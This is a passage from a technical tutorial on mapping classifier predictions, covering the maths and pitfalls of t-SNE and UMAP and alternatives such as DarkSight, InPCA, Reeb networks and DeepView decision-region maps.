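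Gradient descent lowers the objective by repeatedly moving every point a small step. Each step changes the position to

$$y_i\leftarrow y_i+h\left[\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}w_{ij}(y_j-y_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}q_{ij}w_{ij}(y_i-y_j)\right]$$

where $h$ controls the size of the step and the expression in brackets is the gradient of $C$ divided by −4. The sum with $p_{ij}$ pulls a point towards its neighbours in the original vectors. The sum with $q_{ij}$ pushes it away from every point on the map, most strongly from those close by. The points settle where the two forces balance.

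Early in the run, t-SNE multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by a factor $\alpha$ greater than 1, which is called early exaggeration. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 steps, and van der Maaten later used 12 for the first 250. The extra attraction pulls each cluster into a tight ball, which can move past other clusters more easily than a loose one. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, tested a much larger factor, about a tenth of the number of points, on 10,000 images of the digits 0 to 5. Nearly all the clustering happened during early exaggeration, and the rest of the run mostly rearranged the result.

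### When t-SNE must separate the clusters

Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE separates clusters on the map if they are well enough separated in the data. The proofs concern the early exaggeration phase, which is simple enough to analyse.

Linderman and Steinerberger proved that each cluster shrinks on the map under three conditions:

- Any two points in a cluster $A$ of $|A|$ points have an affinity $p_{ij}$ of at least $1/(10n|A|)$.
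- For each point in the cluster, $\alpha h\sum_{j\in A}p_{ij}$ lies between 1/100 and 9/10.
- Every starting position lies in a square of width 0.02 around the origin.

The cluster's diameter then falls exponentially until it is at most

$$c\,h\left(\alpha\sum_{j\notin A}p_{ij}+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant. The bound is small only if the points have almost no affinity for points outside the cluster. The usual settings satisfy the second condition up to roughly 20,000 points, after which the shrinking slows down. But the theorem does not rule out two clusters shrinking onto the same place.

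Arora and colleagues closed this gap by following the centre of each cluster as well. They proved that, with a probability of at least 99% over the random starting positions, every point ends up at least twice as far from points outside its cluster as from points inside it. Their conditions on the data use a typical squared distance $b$ for each cluster and a number $\gamma$ that can be small:

- No two points in a cluster have a squared distance below $b/(1+\gamma)$, and each point has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of $b$.
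- Points in different clusters have a squared distance of at least $(1+\gamma\log n)$ times the larger of the two clusters' values of $b$.
- Each cluster has at least a tenth of the average number of points, and the number of clusters $k$ is well below $n^{1/5}$.

The theorem also requires $h=1$, bandwidths with $\sigma_i^2$ equal to $\gamma/4$ times the squared distance to the nearest neighbour, and an exaggeration factor well above $k^2\sqrt{n}\log n$ but well below $n$.

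With 10,000 points and $\gamma=0.1$, the theorem requires points in different clusters to be only about $1.4\sqrt{b}$ apart. But no two points within a cluster may be closer than $0.95\sqrt{b}$, so a single pair of near-duplicates violates the condition. The comet-shaped classes that Hoyt and Owen found would probably violate it too. The limit on the number of clusters is also strict. For 10,000 inputs, $n^{1/5}$ is about 6.3, so the theorem does not cover an ordinary map of ten classes.

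t-SNE often separates clusters outside these conditions, as the maps of MNIST digits show, so the theorem is better as an explanation of why t-SNE works than as a check on a particular map. Nor does it work in reverse. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025), the main result is that data with almost no separation can produce a map with perfect clusters.

### UMAP's neighbour graph

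McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, introduced a neighbour embedding that has since become a common alternative to t-SNE. UMAP starts by linking each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is the setting n_neighbors. It then gives each link a similarity that depends on how much further away the neighbour is than the nearest one:

$$\mu_{i\to j}=\exp\left(-\frac{d(x_i,x_j)-d(x_i,x_{i_1})}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

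Here $x_{i_1}$ is the nearest neighbour of $x_i$, and UMAP sets $\sigma_i$ so that the $k$ similarities add up to $\log_2 k$. The nearest neighbour always gets a similarity of 1, however far away it is, and points outside the $k$ nearest get 0. For three neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 3, the similarities are 1, 0.41 and 0.17.

UMAP combines the two directions of each link and uses a curve similar to t-SNE's for similarities on the map:

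$$\mu_{ij}=1-(1-\mu_{i\to j})(1-\mu_{j\to i}),\qquad \nu_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+a\|y_i-y_j\|^{2b}}$$

With $a=b=1$, the map curve would be the one t-SNE uses before dividing by the total. UMAP sets $a$ and $b$ from the setting min_dist, fitting the curve so that similarity stays close to 1 up to that distance and then falls. A small min_dist lets neighbours pack tightly, while a large one spreads them out and makes individual points easier to see. Changing min_dist affects only the drawing, not which points are neighbours.

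The published objective compares the two similarities for every pair, up to a constant factor:

$$L=-\sum_{i<j}\left[\mu_{ij}\log\nu_{ij}+(1-\mu_{ij})\log(1-\nu_{ij})\right]$$

The term with $\mu_{ij}$ attracts neighbours, and the term with $1-\mu_{ij}$ repels everything else. Computing the repulsion for all pairs would be slow, so each time UMAP pulls two neighbours together, it pushes one of them away from a few random points, five by default.

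This shortcut changes what UMAP optimises, as Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) showed in *On UMAP's true loss function*. The average weight of the repulsion between two points drops from $1-\mu_{ij}$, which is nearly always close to 1, to

$$r_{ij}=\frac{(d_i+d_j)\,m}{2n}$$

where $m$ is the number of random points and $d_i$ is the total similarity of point $i$ to all others, usually close to $\log_2 k$. With 10,000 points and 15 neighbours, $r_{ij}$ is about 0.002. The map similarity that balances the two forces for a pair is

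$$\nu_{ij}^*=\frac{\mu_{ij}}{\mu_{ij}+r_{ij}}$$

so a link with a similarity of 0.17 has a target of 0.99, almost the same as a link with a similarity of 1. UMAP therefore uses the information about which points are neighbours but discards most of the information about how close they are.

Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on data from worm cells by reversing the similarities, so that the furthest of each cell's neighbours got the highest value. The map looked much the same, and if anything slightly better. They also ran UMAP on 1,000 points in a two-dimensional ring, starting from the correct positions, and it shrank the ring's width almost to a line. On a map of classifier outputs, a thin strand between two clusters may likewise be much wider in the original vectors.

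### Why UMAP's clusters look more separate

Attraction is stronger relative to repulsion in UMAP than in t-SNE. Strong attraction makes clusters compact and leaves empty space between them. With more repulsion, the points in each cluster spread out until the clusters nearly touch. The same vectors can give a wide gap on a UMAP map and a narrow one on a t-SNE map, so the width of the gap is a poor measure of how sure the model was.

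The balance also affects which groups stand out. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia with both methods. UMAP separated the broad topics more clearly, while t-SNE brought out smaller groups within them, such as individual countries. This suggests using UMAP to get an overview of a classifier's classes and t-SNE to look for subtypes.

They also measured how well the methods preserved the neighbours and distances of the original vectors. In the table, neighbour preservation covers each point's ten nearest neighbours, and distance correlation compares all distances between points on the map with the original distances.

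| Data | Neighbour preservation: PCA | t-SNE | UMAP | Distance correlation: PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse brain cells | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Cells from lab-grown brain tissue | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Human genotypes | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

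t-SNE kept the most neighbours on all four datasets, and PCA was best at keeping the overall distances. UMAP beat t-SNE on overall distances only for the mouse cells, so these results give little support to the common belief that UMAP preserves large-scale structure better. None of the datasets contains classifier outputs, which often have fewer dimensions and clearer clusters, and the figures for those could be quite different. Even the best result means that more than half of each point's nearest neighbours on the map were the wrong ones.

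One way to test how much a gap depends on the balance between attraction and repulsion is to keep an exaggeration factor of, say, 4 throughout a t-SNE run. This strengthens the attraction without changing anything else.

### Choosing the settings

Preprocessing comes first because it changes the distances. Many programs assume Euclidean distance, but a simple transformation of the data can produce others. For example, taking the square roots of the probabilities makes Euclidean distance proportional to Hellinger distance. Scaling every feature vector to length 1 gives the same nearest neighbours as cosine distance, and de Bodt and colleagues did this with their Wikipedia vectors. They warn that changing the units of individual coordinates can strongly alter the data. Logits are already on a common scale, so they seldom need to be rescaled one by one.

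Ten logits need no PCA beforehand. When PCA is used to shorten long feature vectors, the share of variance it keeps is worth checking. De Bodt and colleagues kept 50 components for the mouse cells, which held 62.6% of the variance. After a loss of that size, a second map with more components would show whether the discarded part matters.

The starting positions matter because both methods can get stuck in an arrangement that no small movement improves. Linderman and Steinerberger ran t-SNE with its default settings on points along a simple line, and the random start left the line tangled. Starting from a PCA map avoids many such tangles and gives the large-scale layout some basis in the data. The t-SNE program that de Bodt and colleagues used starts from a PCA map by default. UMAP starts from a spectral layout, computed from the eigenvectors of a matrix describing the neighbour graph. According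 to Damrich and Hamprecht, Kobak and Linderman attribute UMAP's reputation for better large-scale structure to this start, and found that t-SNE also improves with an informative start.

Perplexity in t-SNE and n_neighbors in UMAP set the scale of the structure on the map. Van der Maaten and Hinton suggested a perplexity between 5 and 50, and de Bodt and colleagues used the defaults of 30 for t-SNE and 15 neighbours for UMAP. Small values can bring out small groups. If a subtype has only 20 images, a perplexity of 50 would attract them to images outside the subtype. Arora and colleagues argue that the perplexity should be roughly the size of the expected clusters, which would mean 1,000 for a class of 1,000 images. Their advice comes from an analysis of ideal, round clusters and leads to values far above those commonly used. A sensible compromise is to start with the default, then try a value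 several times smaller and one several times larger. De Bodt and colleagues advise reporting the range of values tried and leaving technical settings, such as those for the optimisation, at their defaults.

One run is not enough to trust a detail, since Rauber and colleagues saw outliers appear and vanish when the random start changed. De Bodt and colleagues do not recommend a number of runs, but about five take little computing time for 10,000 inputs and are enough to expose an unstable pattern. Repeating t-SNE from the same PCA start is a weak test because the result will be nearly identical. Using different random starts, or leaving out a different tenth of the inputs each time, is better. Runs with the same inputs and perplexity can also be compared by their final KL divergence, where lower is better.

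Two dimensions are usually right for a picture, since a third gives the points more room but is hard to read on a page. De Bodt and colleagues advise against using a two-dimensional map for further computation, such as finding clusters automatically, because its distortions would carry over into the result. t-SNE is normally limited to two or three dimensions, whereas McInnes and colleagues designed UMAP to work with any number. Some researchers use UMAP to reduce their data to between five and ten dimensions and look for clusters there, but de Bodt and colleagues think this approach needs more validation. It has little benefit with ten logits, since a clustering algorithm can use the original vectors directly.

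## Mapping methods designed for classifier predictions

t-SNE and UMAP treat a prediction vector like any other list of numbers. They make no use of the fact that the numbers are probabilities, or that the practitioner can run the classifier again on new inputs. Several methods use one or both of these facts, at some cost in time or simplicity.

### DarkSight

DarkSight builds on distillation, which trains a small model, the student, to reproduce a large model's predictions. The student normally receives the same inputs as the large model, but DarkSight's student receives only an input's two coordinates on the map and has to produce the classifier's whole prediction vector from them. Training adjusts the student and the coordinates together, so each input moves to a point from which the student can reproduce the classifier's prediction for that input.

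If $\pi_i$ is the prediction vector for input $i$ and $y_i$ is its position on the map, Xu and colleagues minimise the average symmetric KL divergence between the two models' predictions:

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{sym}}\big(\pi_i,\ P_S(\cdot\mid y_i)\big)$$

The student $P_S$ is a naive Bayes classifier. Each class $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$ on the map, a bump of fixed width around that centre, and a weight $w_k$. The student's probability for a class is the weighted height of its bump, divided by the total for all classes:

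$$P_S(k\mid y)=\frac{w_k\,t(y;\mu_k)}{\sum_l w_l\,t(y;\mu_l)},\qquad t(y;\mu)\propto\left(1+\frac{\|y-\mu\|^2}{2s^2}\right)^{-2}$$

The bumps are Student t-distributions with two degrees of freedom, and $s^2$ is about 1.5 for ten classes. Xu and colleagues also tried Gaussian bumps, but with those the class centres did not always end up among their own class's points.

The shape of the bumps determines where doubtful inputs go. Suppose cat and dog have equal weights and their centres are 3.75 apart. At the cat centre, the student's probability for cat is about 32 times that for dog, as in a prediction of 0.95 for cat and 0.03 for dog. Ten units from there, directly away from the dog centre, the ratio is only about 3.5. Inputs with confident predictions therefore gather near the centres, while doubtful ones lie between clusters or at their outer edges. One handwritten digit at the edge of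 its cluster had a probability of 0.52 of being a 2, with most of the rest spread over 0, 9, 3 and 8.

Two coordinates can't reproduce every ten-class prediction exactly. On all three datasets that Xu and colleagues tested, the student's top class matched the classifier's for at least 99.7% of inputs, but the other probabilities matched less well. The average symmetric KL divergence was 0.025 on CIFAR-10, 0.070 on MNIST and 0.383 on CIFAR-100. The predictions for photographs a and b in the earlier example, which differ only in whether dog or airplane is the second choice, have a divergence of 0.04. The MNIST map may therefore lose some of the dark knowledge it was meant to show, although a few badly fitted inputs could account for much of the average.

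### How DarkSight compares with t-SNE

Xu and colleagues proposed four principles for a map of predictions:

- Cluster preservation: points form clusters by predicted class, and confidence falls from the centre of each cluster outwards.
- Global fidelity: the closer two clusters are, the more likely the classifier is to confuse their classes.
- Outlier identification: inputs with unusual prediction vectors are easy to find.
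- Local fidelity: points close together on the map have similar prediction vectors.

They mapped the predictions of three networks: LeNet on MNIST (98.2% accurate), VGG16 on CIFAR-10 (94.0%) and a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100 (79.2%). Each map showed 10,000 inputs that the network had not trained on. For comparison, they ran t-SNE on the probabilities, the logits and the penultimate features, tried perplexities from 2 to 80, and reported the best result for each evaluation. Their ratings were:

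| Method | Cluster preservation | Global fidelity | Outlier identification | Local fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkSight | Good | Good | Good | Acceptable |
| t-SNE, probabilities | Acceptable | Bad | Bad | Good |
| t-SNE, logits | Bad | Acceptable | Acceptable | Bad |
| t-SNE, penultimate features | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |

For cluster preservation, they coloured 500 of the MNIST points by entropy. t-SNE scattered the inputs the classifier was unsure about throughout the clusters, so someone looking for likely errors only at the edges would have missed many of them. The 38 images that the classifier couldn't clearly identify as bird or airplane, which t-SNE packed into a small area, are another example.

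The evidence is mixed on whether the global layout of these maps reflects which classes the network confuses. Both methods sometimes put commonly confused classes far apart or rarely confused classes side by side. But when two clusters directly touched on a DarkSight map, the network nearly always confused their classes. On the CIFAR-10 map, the animals lay on one side and the vehicles on the other, and the only bridge between the groups joined birds to airplanes. The network confused birds and airplanes 24 times, more than any other animal-vehicle pair. The arrangement changed little when Xu and colleagues repeated the run.

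They tested the other two principles quantitatively. The density of points generally indicated likely errors better on a DarkSight map than on a t-SNE map. For local fidelity, they measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the predictions of neighbouring points. t-SNE on probabilities did best for small neighbourhoods and DarkSight for large ones.

These ratings favour DarkSight partly because Xu and colleagues chose the principles and judged the first two largely by eye. The student model's design also makes the first principle easy for DarkSight to satisfy. All four principles concern predictions, so a map of penultimate features scores badly even if it separates useful subtypes. DarkSight cannot separate subtypes whose prediction vectors are identical. The experiments are good evidence that t-SNE can hide doubtful predictions, but weaker evidence that DarkSight makes better maps in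 general.

The two methods had similar running times. With 10,000 inputs and ten classes, DarkSight took 6 or 12 minutes on an ordinary processor, depending on the training procedure, and the t-SNE program that Xu and colleagues used took about 12. A graphics processor cut DarkSight's time to between 48 and 90 seconds. DarkSight's running time grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

Xu and colleagues also describe a much simpler version. If the student computes its logits as a linear function of the position, and training minimises the squared error in the logits, a standard matrix decomposition gives the best map directly. Apart from the scale of the axes, the result is PCA on the logits without first subtracting their average. A PCA map of centred logits is therefore a preview of this kind of map that takes little compute. Another variant trains a neural network to turn prediction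 vectors into positions, so new points can be added later.

### Intensive PCA

PCA can also use a distance designed for probabilities. Quinn, Clement and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing probabilistic models*, introduced intensive PCA, or InPCA, which starts from the overlap $B$ between two predictions:

$$B(P,Q)=\sum_k\sqrt{p_kq_k},\qquad d^2(P,Q)=-8\log B(P,Q)$$

The squared Hellinger distance is $1-B$, so the Hellinger distance ranks pairs of predictions in the same order as the intensive distance. The two differ most for confident predictions of different classes. Suppose a three-class model gives one image a probability of 0.999 for cat and another the same probability for dog, with the remainder split evenly between the other two classes. The Hellinger distance between these predictions is 0.98. Raising both probabilities to 0.999999 increases it only to 0.999, because it can't exceed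 1, while the intensive distance rises from 5.0 to 7.2.

Quinn and colleagues derived this distance by imagining $N$ independent labels drawn from each prediction. The overlap between the two sets of draws is $B^N$, and on their scale the squared Hellinger distance per draw is

$$d_N^2=\frac{8(1-B^N)}{N}$$

With many draws, almost any two different predictions become easy to tell apart, and the distances between them become nearly equal. To undo this crowding, Quinn and colleagues let the number of draws $N$ shrink towards zero, where the expression approaches $-8\log B$.

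To make the map, InPCA computes a matrix of $4\log B$ for every pair of inputs, then subtracts the row and column averages to centre the points on zero. The eigenvectors of this centred matrix, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, give the coordinates. With Euclidean distances, the same steps would give an ordinary PCA map. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) describes a version that uses the symmetric KL divergence instead.

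The intensive distance used by InPCA does not obey the triangle inequality. In a two-class model, a prediction of 50% cat and 50% dog is 1.67 from complete certainty about either class, but the two certain predictions are infinitely far apart. Ordinary distances between points on a page cannot represent this, so InPCA uses axes with negative eigenvalues, along which separation reduces the squared distance between two points instead of increasing it. Points far apart along such an axis may therefore be more alike than they look, so the map should show the sign of each axis's eigenvalue.

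InPCA has no settings to tune and no random start, and its axes come in order of importance. Quinn and colleagues used it to follow a network learning to classify MNIST digits. The predictions for 10,000 test images formed a single cloud before training and ten clusters after 2,000 passes through the data. They did not measure the quality of these maps or compare them with t-SNE maps. They did compare the two methods on the predictions of a cosmological model, where InPCA's first two axes followed two physical parameters and t-SNE recovered only one.

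InPCA, like PCA, has difficulty with many classes. Memory is another limit, because InPCA uses a matrix with an entry for every pair of inputs. For 10,000 inputs, the matrix takes about 800 megabytes at eight bytes per entry.

### Reeb networks

Liu, Dey and Gleich (2022), in *Topological structure of complex predictions*, replace the scatter plot with a network of small groups of inputs, called a Reeb network. The method needs a graph that links similar inputs, which the practitioner can make by joining each input to its nearest neighbours in the penultimate features. It also needs the probability of each class, called a "lens". Using both lets the network separate inputs that have similar predictions but different features, which DarkSight cannot do.

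The first step smooths the probabilities over the neighbour graph, so that they do not jump sharply between linked inputs:

$$P^{(t+1)}=(1-\alpha)P+\alpha D^{-1}AP^{(t)}$$

The matrix $P$ holds the original prediction vectors, one per row, and $P^{(0)}=P$. The matrix $A$ records which inputs are linked, and $D$ holds each input's number of links, so each row of $D^{-1}AP^{(t)}$ is the average prediction of one input's neighbours. With $\alpha=0.5$, an input's cat probability of 0.9 becomes 0.7 after one step if its neighbours average 0.5. After the last step, the method rescales each lens to run from 0 to 1.

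The method then splits the inputs repeatedly:

1. Within a group of inputs, find the lens whose values vary most.
2. Cut its range in half and extend the lower half slightly, so that the halves overlap. If the cat lens runs from 0.2 to 0.8, a 10% overlap gives halves of 0.2–0.53 and 0.5–0.8.
3. Divide each half into separate groups wherever no links in the neighbour graph connect its inputs.
4. Split each new group in the same way until it is small enough or its lenses hardly vary.

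An input in the overlap can belong to two groups, and the method links any two groups that share an input. It then merges very small groups with others and adds a few links to connect isolated pieces. The drawing shows each group as a pie chart of its predicted classes, so a boundary between classes appears as a chain of pie charts that each contain more than one class.

Mapper, the older method that Liu and colleagues extended, cuts every lens into fixed bins. Ten lenses with ten bins each would make ten billion combinations, nearly all of them empty. When Liu and colleagues tried Mapper on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, about 28% of the images ended up in tiny pieces or were treated as noise. Repeated splitting avoids this problem, but it has eight settings:

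| Setting | What it controls | Suggested value |
|---|---|---|
| $K$ | Group size at which splitting stops | 5% of the smallest class |
| $d$ | Variation in a lens below which splitting stops | 0 or 0.001 |
| $r$ | Overlap between halves | 1% |
| $s_1$ | Size up to which a group merges with another | 5 inputs |
| $s_2$ | Size up to which an isolated piece gets an extra link | 5 groups |
| $\alpha$ | Weight of the neighbours in smoothing | 0.5 |
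| $S$ | Number of smoothing steps | 5 or 10 |
| $f$ | Distance used to choose merges and extra links | Largest difference in any smoothed probability |

The size $K$ and the overlap $r$ matter most. A large value of either can mix different classes, and a small $K$ produces too many groups to inspect. In one dataset of 39,747 products, Liu and colleagues saw the same main confusions with $K$ between 100 and 200 and overlaps between 0.5% and 1.5%. They chose these settings by inspecting the results and describe automatic selection as an open question.

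### Estimating errors without true labels

A Reeb network can also indicate which predictions are likely to be wrong. The estimate uses the labels of the training examples but does not need labels for the inputs it checks. Liu and colleagues first turn the network back into a graph of individual inputs, keeping the neighbour links within each group and the links added later. They then spread the training labels through this graph:

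$$\hat P^{(t+1)}=(1-\alpha)\hat P^{(0)}+\alpha D_R^{-1}A_R\hat P^{(t)}$$

In $\hat P^{(0)}$, each training example has a 1 for its own label and a 0 for every other class, and all other inputs have only zeros. $A_R$ and $D_R$ describe the new graph. After 10 or 20 steps, the method rescales each row to sum to 1. The estimated error is 1 minus the value for the class the model predicted. If a model labels an image "cat" but the nearby training examples are mostly dogs, the estimate is high.

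Liu and colleagues compared this estimate with a simpler one, 1 minus the model's probability for its prediction. They scored each estimate by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher estimated error than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 0.5. On an artificial dataset of 1,000 points in a spiral, the AUC was 0.95 for the Reeb network and 0.87 for the simpler estimate. For a model that predicts whether variants of the BRCA1 gene are harmful, the figures were 0.90 and 0.66.

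They also reversed the gene model's prediction wherever the estimated error exceeded the model's probability for that prediction. Accuracy rose from 87% to 98% on the training variants and from 78% to 86% on the test variants. The test result is more meaningful because a training variant's own label contributes to its estimate. But much of the improvement could come from consulting nearby labels rather than from the Reeb network itself. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other methods can produce similar estimates, but argue that theirs has the advantage of a picture that lets people see why a prediction looks doubtful.

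### Reeb networks at scale

The largest test compared two networks' predictions for 1.3 million ImageNet images, using 2,000 lenses. Building the Reeb network took 7.24 hours on a large server, not counting the time to compute predictions and neighbours. The same step took seven seconds for 13,394 images in ten classes. The larger Reeb network had 63,239 groups in 3,395 separate pieces. The largest piece had 169 groups, so a person could inspect any single piece, but not all of them.

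Liu and colleagues report that their method was 2 to 15 times faster than t-SNE and 2 to 8 times faster than UMAP on four datasets. The comparison seems to favour Reeb networks, because their reported times start from a finished neighbour graph, whereas t-SNE and UMAP normally have to find the neighbours first. On the gene data, preparation took 21 seconds, including the neighbour search, and building the Reeb network took 3 seconds.

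Neighbouring gene variants came from the same part of the gene more often in Reeb networks than in two-dimensional t-SNE and UMAP maps, both run with default settings. UMAP improved with ten dimensions, which suggests that part of the difference came from squeezing the data into two. A Reeb network avoids losing information this way by recording relationships as links, but the distance between two unlinked pieces of the drawing has no clear meaning.

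### Drawing the decision regions

A scatter plot shows the model's predictions only at the mapped inputs, while a decision-region map also colours the space between them by the class the model would predict there. This requires an inverse mapping, which turns any position on the map into an artificial input that the model can classify.

Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, start by changing the distance between two images. They take evenly spaced points $p_0,\dots,p_m$ along the straight line from one image to the other and add up the changes along the way:

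$$d(x,y)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,d_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(f(p_{i-1}),f(p_i)\big)+\lambda\,\|p_i-p_{i-1}\|\Big]$$

Here $f$ gives the classifier's prediction vector, $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the pixels relative to the predictions. Following the line keeps two images apart if they have the same prediction but the model predicts another class between them. Comparing only their prediction vectors would put them together.

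DeepView makes a UMAP map from these distances and lays a fine grid over it. For each grid position, it builds an artificial image, a weighted average of learned images that gives the most weight to those nearby on the map. The classifier's prediction for the artificial image sets the background colour, and its certainty sets the strength of the colour.

Schulz and colleagues tested DeepView on 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and a network with 91.7% accuracy. A photograph's five nearest neighbours on the DeepView map correctly indicated the network's prediction for 96.3% of the photographs, compared with 18.3% on a UMAP map of the raw pixels. The comparison is unequal because DeepView's distance already includes the predictions. UMAP on the prediction vectors would have been a stronger baseline.

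The background colours were less accurate away from the mapped photographs. The artificial image got the same prediction as the original for 99.5% of the photographs used to fit the inverse mapping and 83.3% of other photographs, so about one in six of the others had the wrong colour behind it. On Fashion-MNIST the figures were 98.6% and 95.0%.

Even so, the background can show things that a scatter plot doesn't. Schulz and colleagues added a ship photograph that they altered to make the network classify it as a car. On the map, it lay in a small "car" region surrounded by the "ship" region, and the artificial images from that small region still looked like ships. In a second experiment, they trained a clothing classifier to label bags with a small pattern as trousers. The artificial images from part of the trousers region showed bags with that pattern, which revealed the manipulation.

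Computing the distances between the 600 images in the clothing experiment took about 90 seconds. The time grows with the square of the number of images, so 10,000 images would take about seven hours. *Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs* (2024) extends DeepView to language models and adds visual cues to help users judge parts of the picture. In *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems*, Jorgensen, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose another way to show class boundaries, which combines supervised and unsupervised mapping, and demonstrate it on chemistry problems.

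A more recent method makes the map from Shapley values, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. In *ShapDBM*, Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026) compared it with decision-region maps made from the raw pixels, using t-SNE for both. They measured map accuracy, the share of images that land on the colour of their predicted class.

| Images | Classifier accuracy | Map accuracy: pixels | Map accuracy: Shapley values |
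|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| SVHN | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-4 | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

Using Shapley values made the SVHN map much more accurate but the other two slightly less accurate. More than half of the CIFAR-4 images lay on the wrong colour, and early maps of all ten CIFAR-10 classes had under 20% accuracy. The full SVHN calculation took about 21 hours, but a sample of 10,000 images gave similar map accuracy in about three.

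The SVHN map separated light digits from dark ones, as Rauber and colleagues had also found, but Watkin and colleagues saw the split mainly in the 3s and 7s. Reducing the images in only those two classes to their edges raised the classifier's accuracy by 1.3%, twice the gain Rauber and colleagues got with the same type of network by doing this for every class. The result is hard to interpret because choosing which new images to filter requires already knowing their class.

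All these maps colour only a two-dimensional surface through the space of possible images, so they leave out most of that space, and two regions that look separate on the map may be connected elsewhere. The artificial images can also be unrealistic, and for CIFAR-4 they did not resemble the originals. Watkin and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the aim is to explore the classifier and not the data, but some of the colours therefore show the model's predictions for images it would never be given in use.

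### When the extra cost is worthwhile

t-SNE on the prediction vectors is usually enough for a first look at which classes a model confuses. DarkSight is worth running when the doubtful inputs themselves are of interest, because t-SNE can hide them and the computing time is similar. It is a poor choice for finding subtypes, for which t-SNE on the penultimate features is simpler and more suitable.

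InPCA suits a model with few classes and up to about 10,000 predictions, especially when random differences between runs would be a nuisance, such as when a single map combines a model's predictions from several stages of training.

Reeb networks are useful when there are hundreds of thousands of inputs or hundreds of classes, because a scatter plot would be mostly overlapping dots. They are also useful when the training labels are available and the goal is to list suspicious predictions. For a few thousand inputs in ten classes, choosing a Reeb network's settings may take longer than inspecting a t-SNE map.

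A decision-region map is best used for a few hundred inputs in a suspicious area, such as the area around a possible adversarial example. Before relying on a coloured region, the practitioner should look at the artificial images used to colour it and check how many held-out inputs fall on the right colour.

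## How a map can show false structure or hide real structure

A tidy t-SNE or UMAP map can still be wrong. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists three known faults of both methods: they exaggerate differences between clusters, lose variation in density, and suggest trajectories (continuous paths between groups) that do not exist. Maps can also hide clusters and outliers. Many of these errors come from how the methods turn distances into affinities, so running the optimisation longer does not remove them.

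### Clusters that look stronger than they are

Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance has no effect on a t-SNE map. The height of the bell curve becomes

$$e^{-(\|x_i-x_j\|^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}=e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}$$

The first factor is the same for all of point $i$'s neighbours, so it cancels when t-SNE divides each height by their total. The affinities and their entropy are therefore unchanged at any given bandwidth, and t-SNE chooses the same bandwidth as before.

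The separation between groups can change a great deal. The silhouette score of a point is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between any two inputs in the same group and 9 between inputs in different groups. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives these results:

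| | Original | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a group | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between groups | 9 | 109 |
| Distance within a group | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between groups | 3 | 10.44 |
| Curve height between groups, relative to within (bandwidth 1) | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |

t-SNE would draw the same map for both datasets if it started from the same positions. The gap between the groups would be the same, even though an input in the second dataset is only 4% further from the other group than from its own.

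Bergam and colleagues prove that, for any grouped dataset and any factor between 0 and 1, they can construct an "impostor" dataset whose silhouette score is the original score multiplied by that factor. t-SNE has exactly the same possible maps for the impostor as for the original, at every perplexity. Even a map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with a score close to 0.

Researchers took a well-known dataset of 2,638 cells, each described by 50 numbers, and built an impostor, a different dataset designed to give the same t-SNE map. The two t-SNE maps were almost indistinguishable. UMAP also drew similar clusters for both datasets, but in different positions. If the vectors are first shortened with PCA, the t-SNE maps no longer have to match exactly, but in tests on 1,000 artificial points, datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar maps.

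This property of t-SNE can also be useful. Random noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, so t-SNE partly filters it out. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two bell-shaped clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The distances became more nearly equal as the number of dimensions rose, but t-SNE still showed the two clusters. A clear gap on a map may therefore mean that t-SNE has either recovered a real division from noisy data or exaggerated a slight one.

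### Small changes that redraw the map

When all the distances between points are nearly equal, tiny differences determine the map. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all the same distance apart, then changed the squared distances by at most 1%. Different changes of this size produced very different t-SNE maps, and UMAP was also unstable on the same data.

It has been proved that any two maps t-SNE can produce from the same number of points can come from two datasets with almost identical distances. Distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, so a cluster on a map may depend on differences smaller than the noise in the vectors.

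### Clusters that disappear

A single extra point can hide two real clusters on a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two bell-shaped clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. They then added one "poison point" at the average of all the others. The two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map but remained on the PCA map. The same thing happened with 5,000 points.

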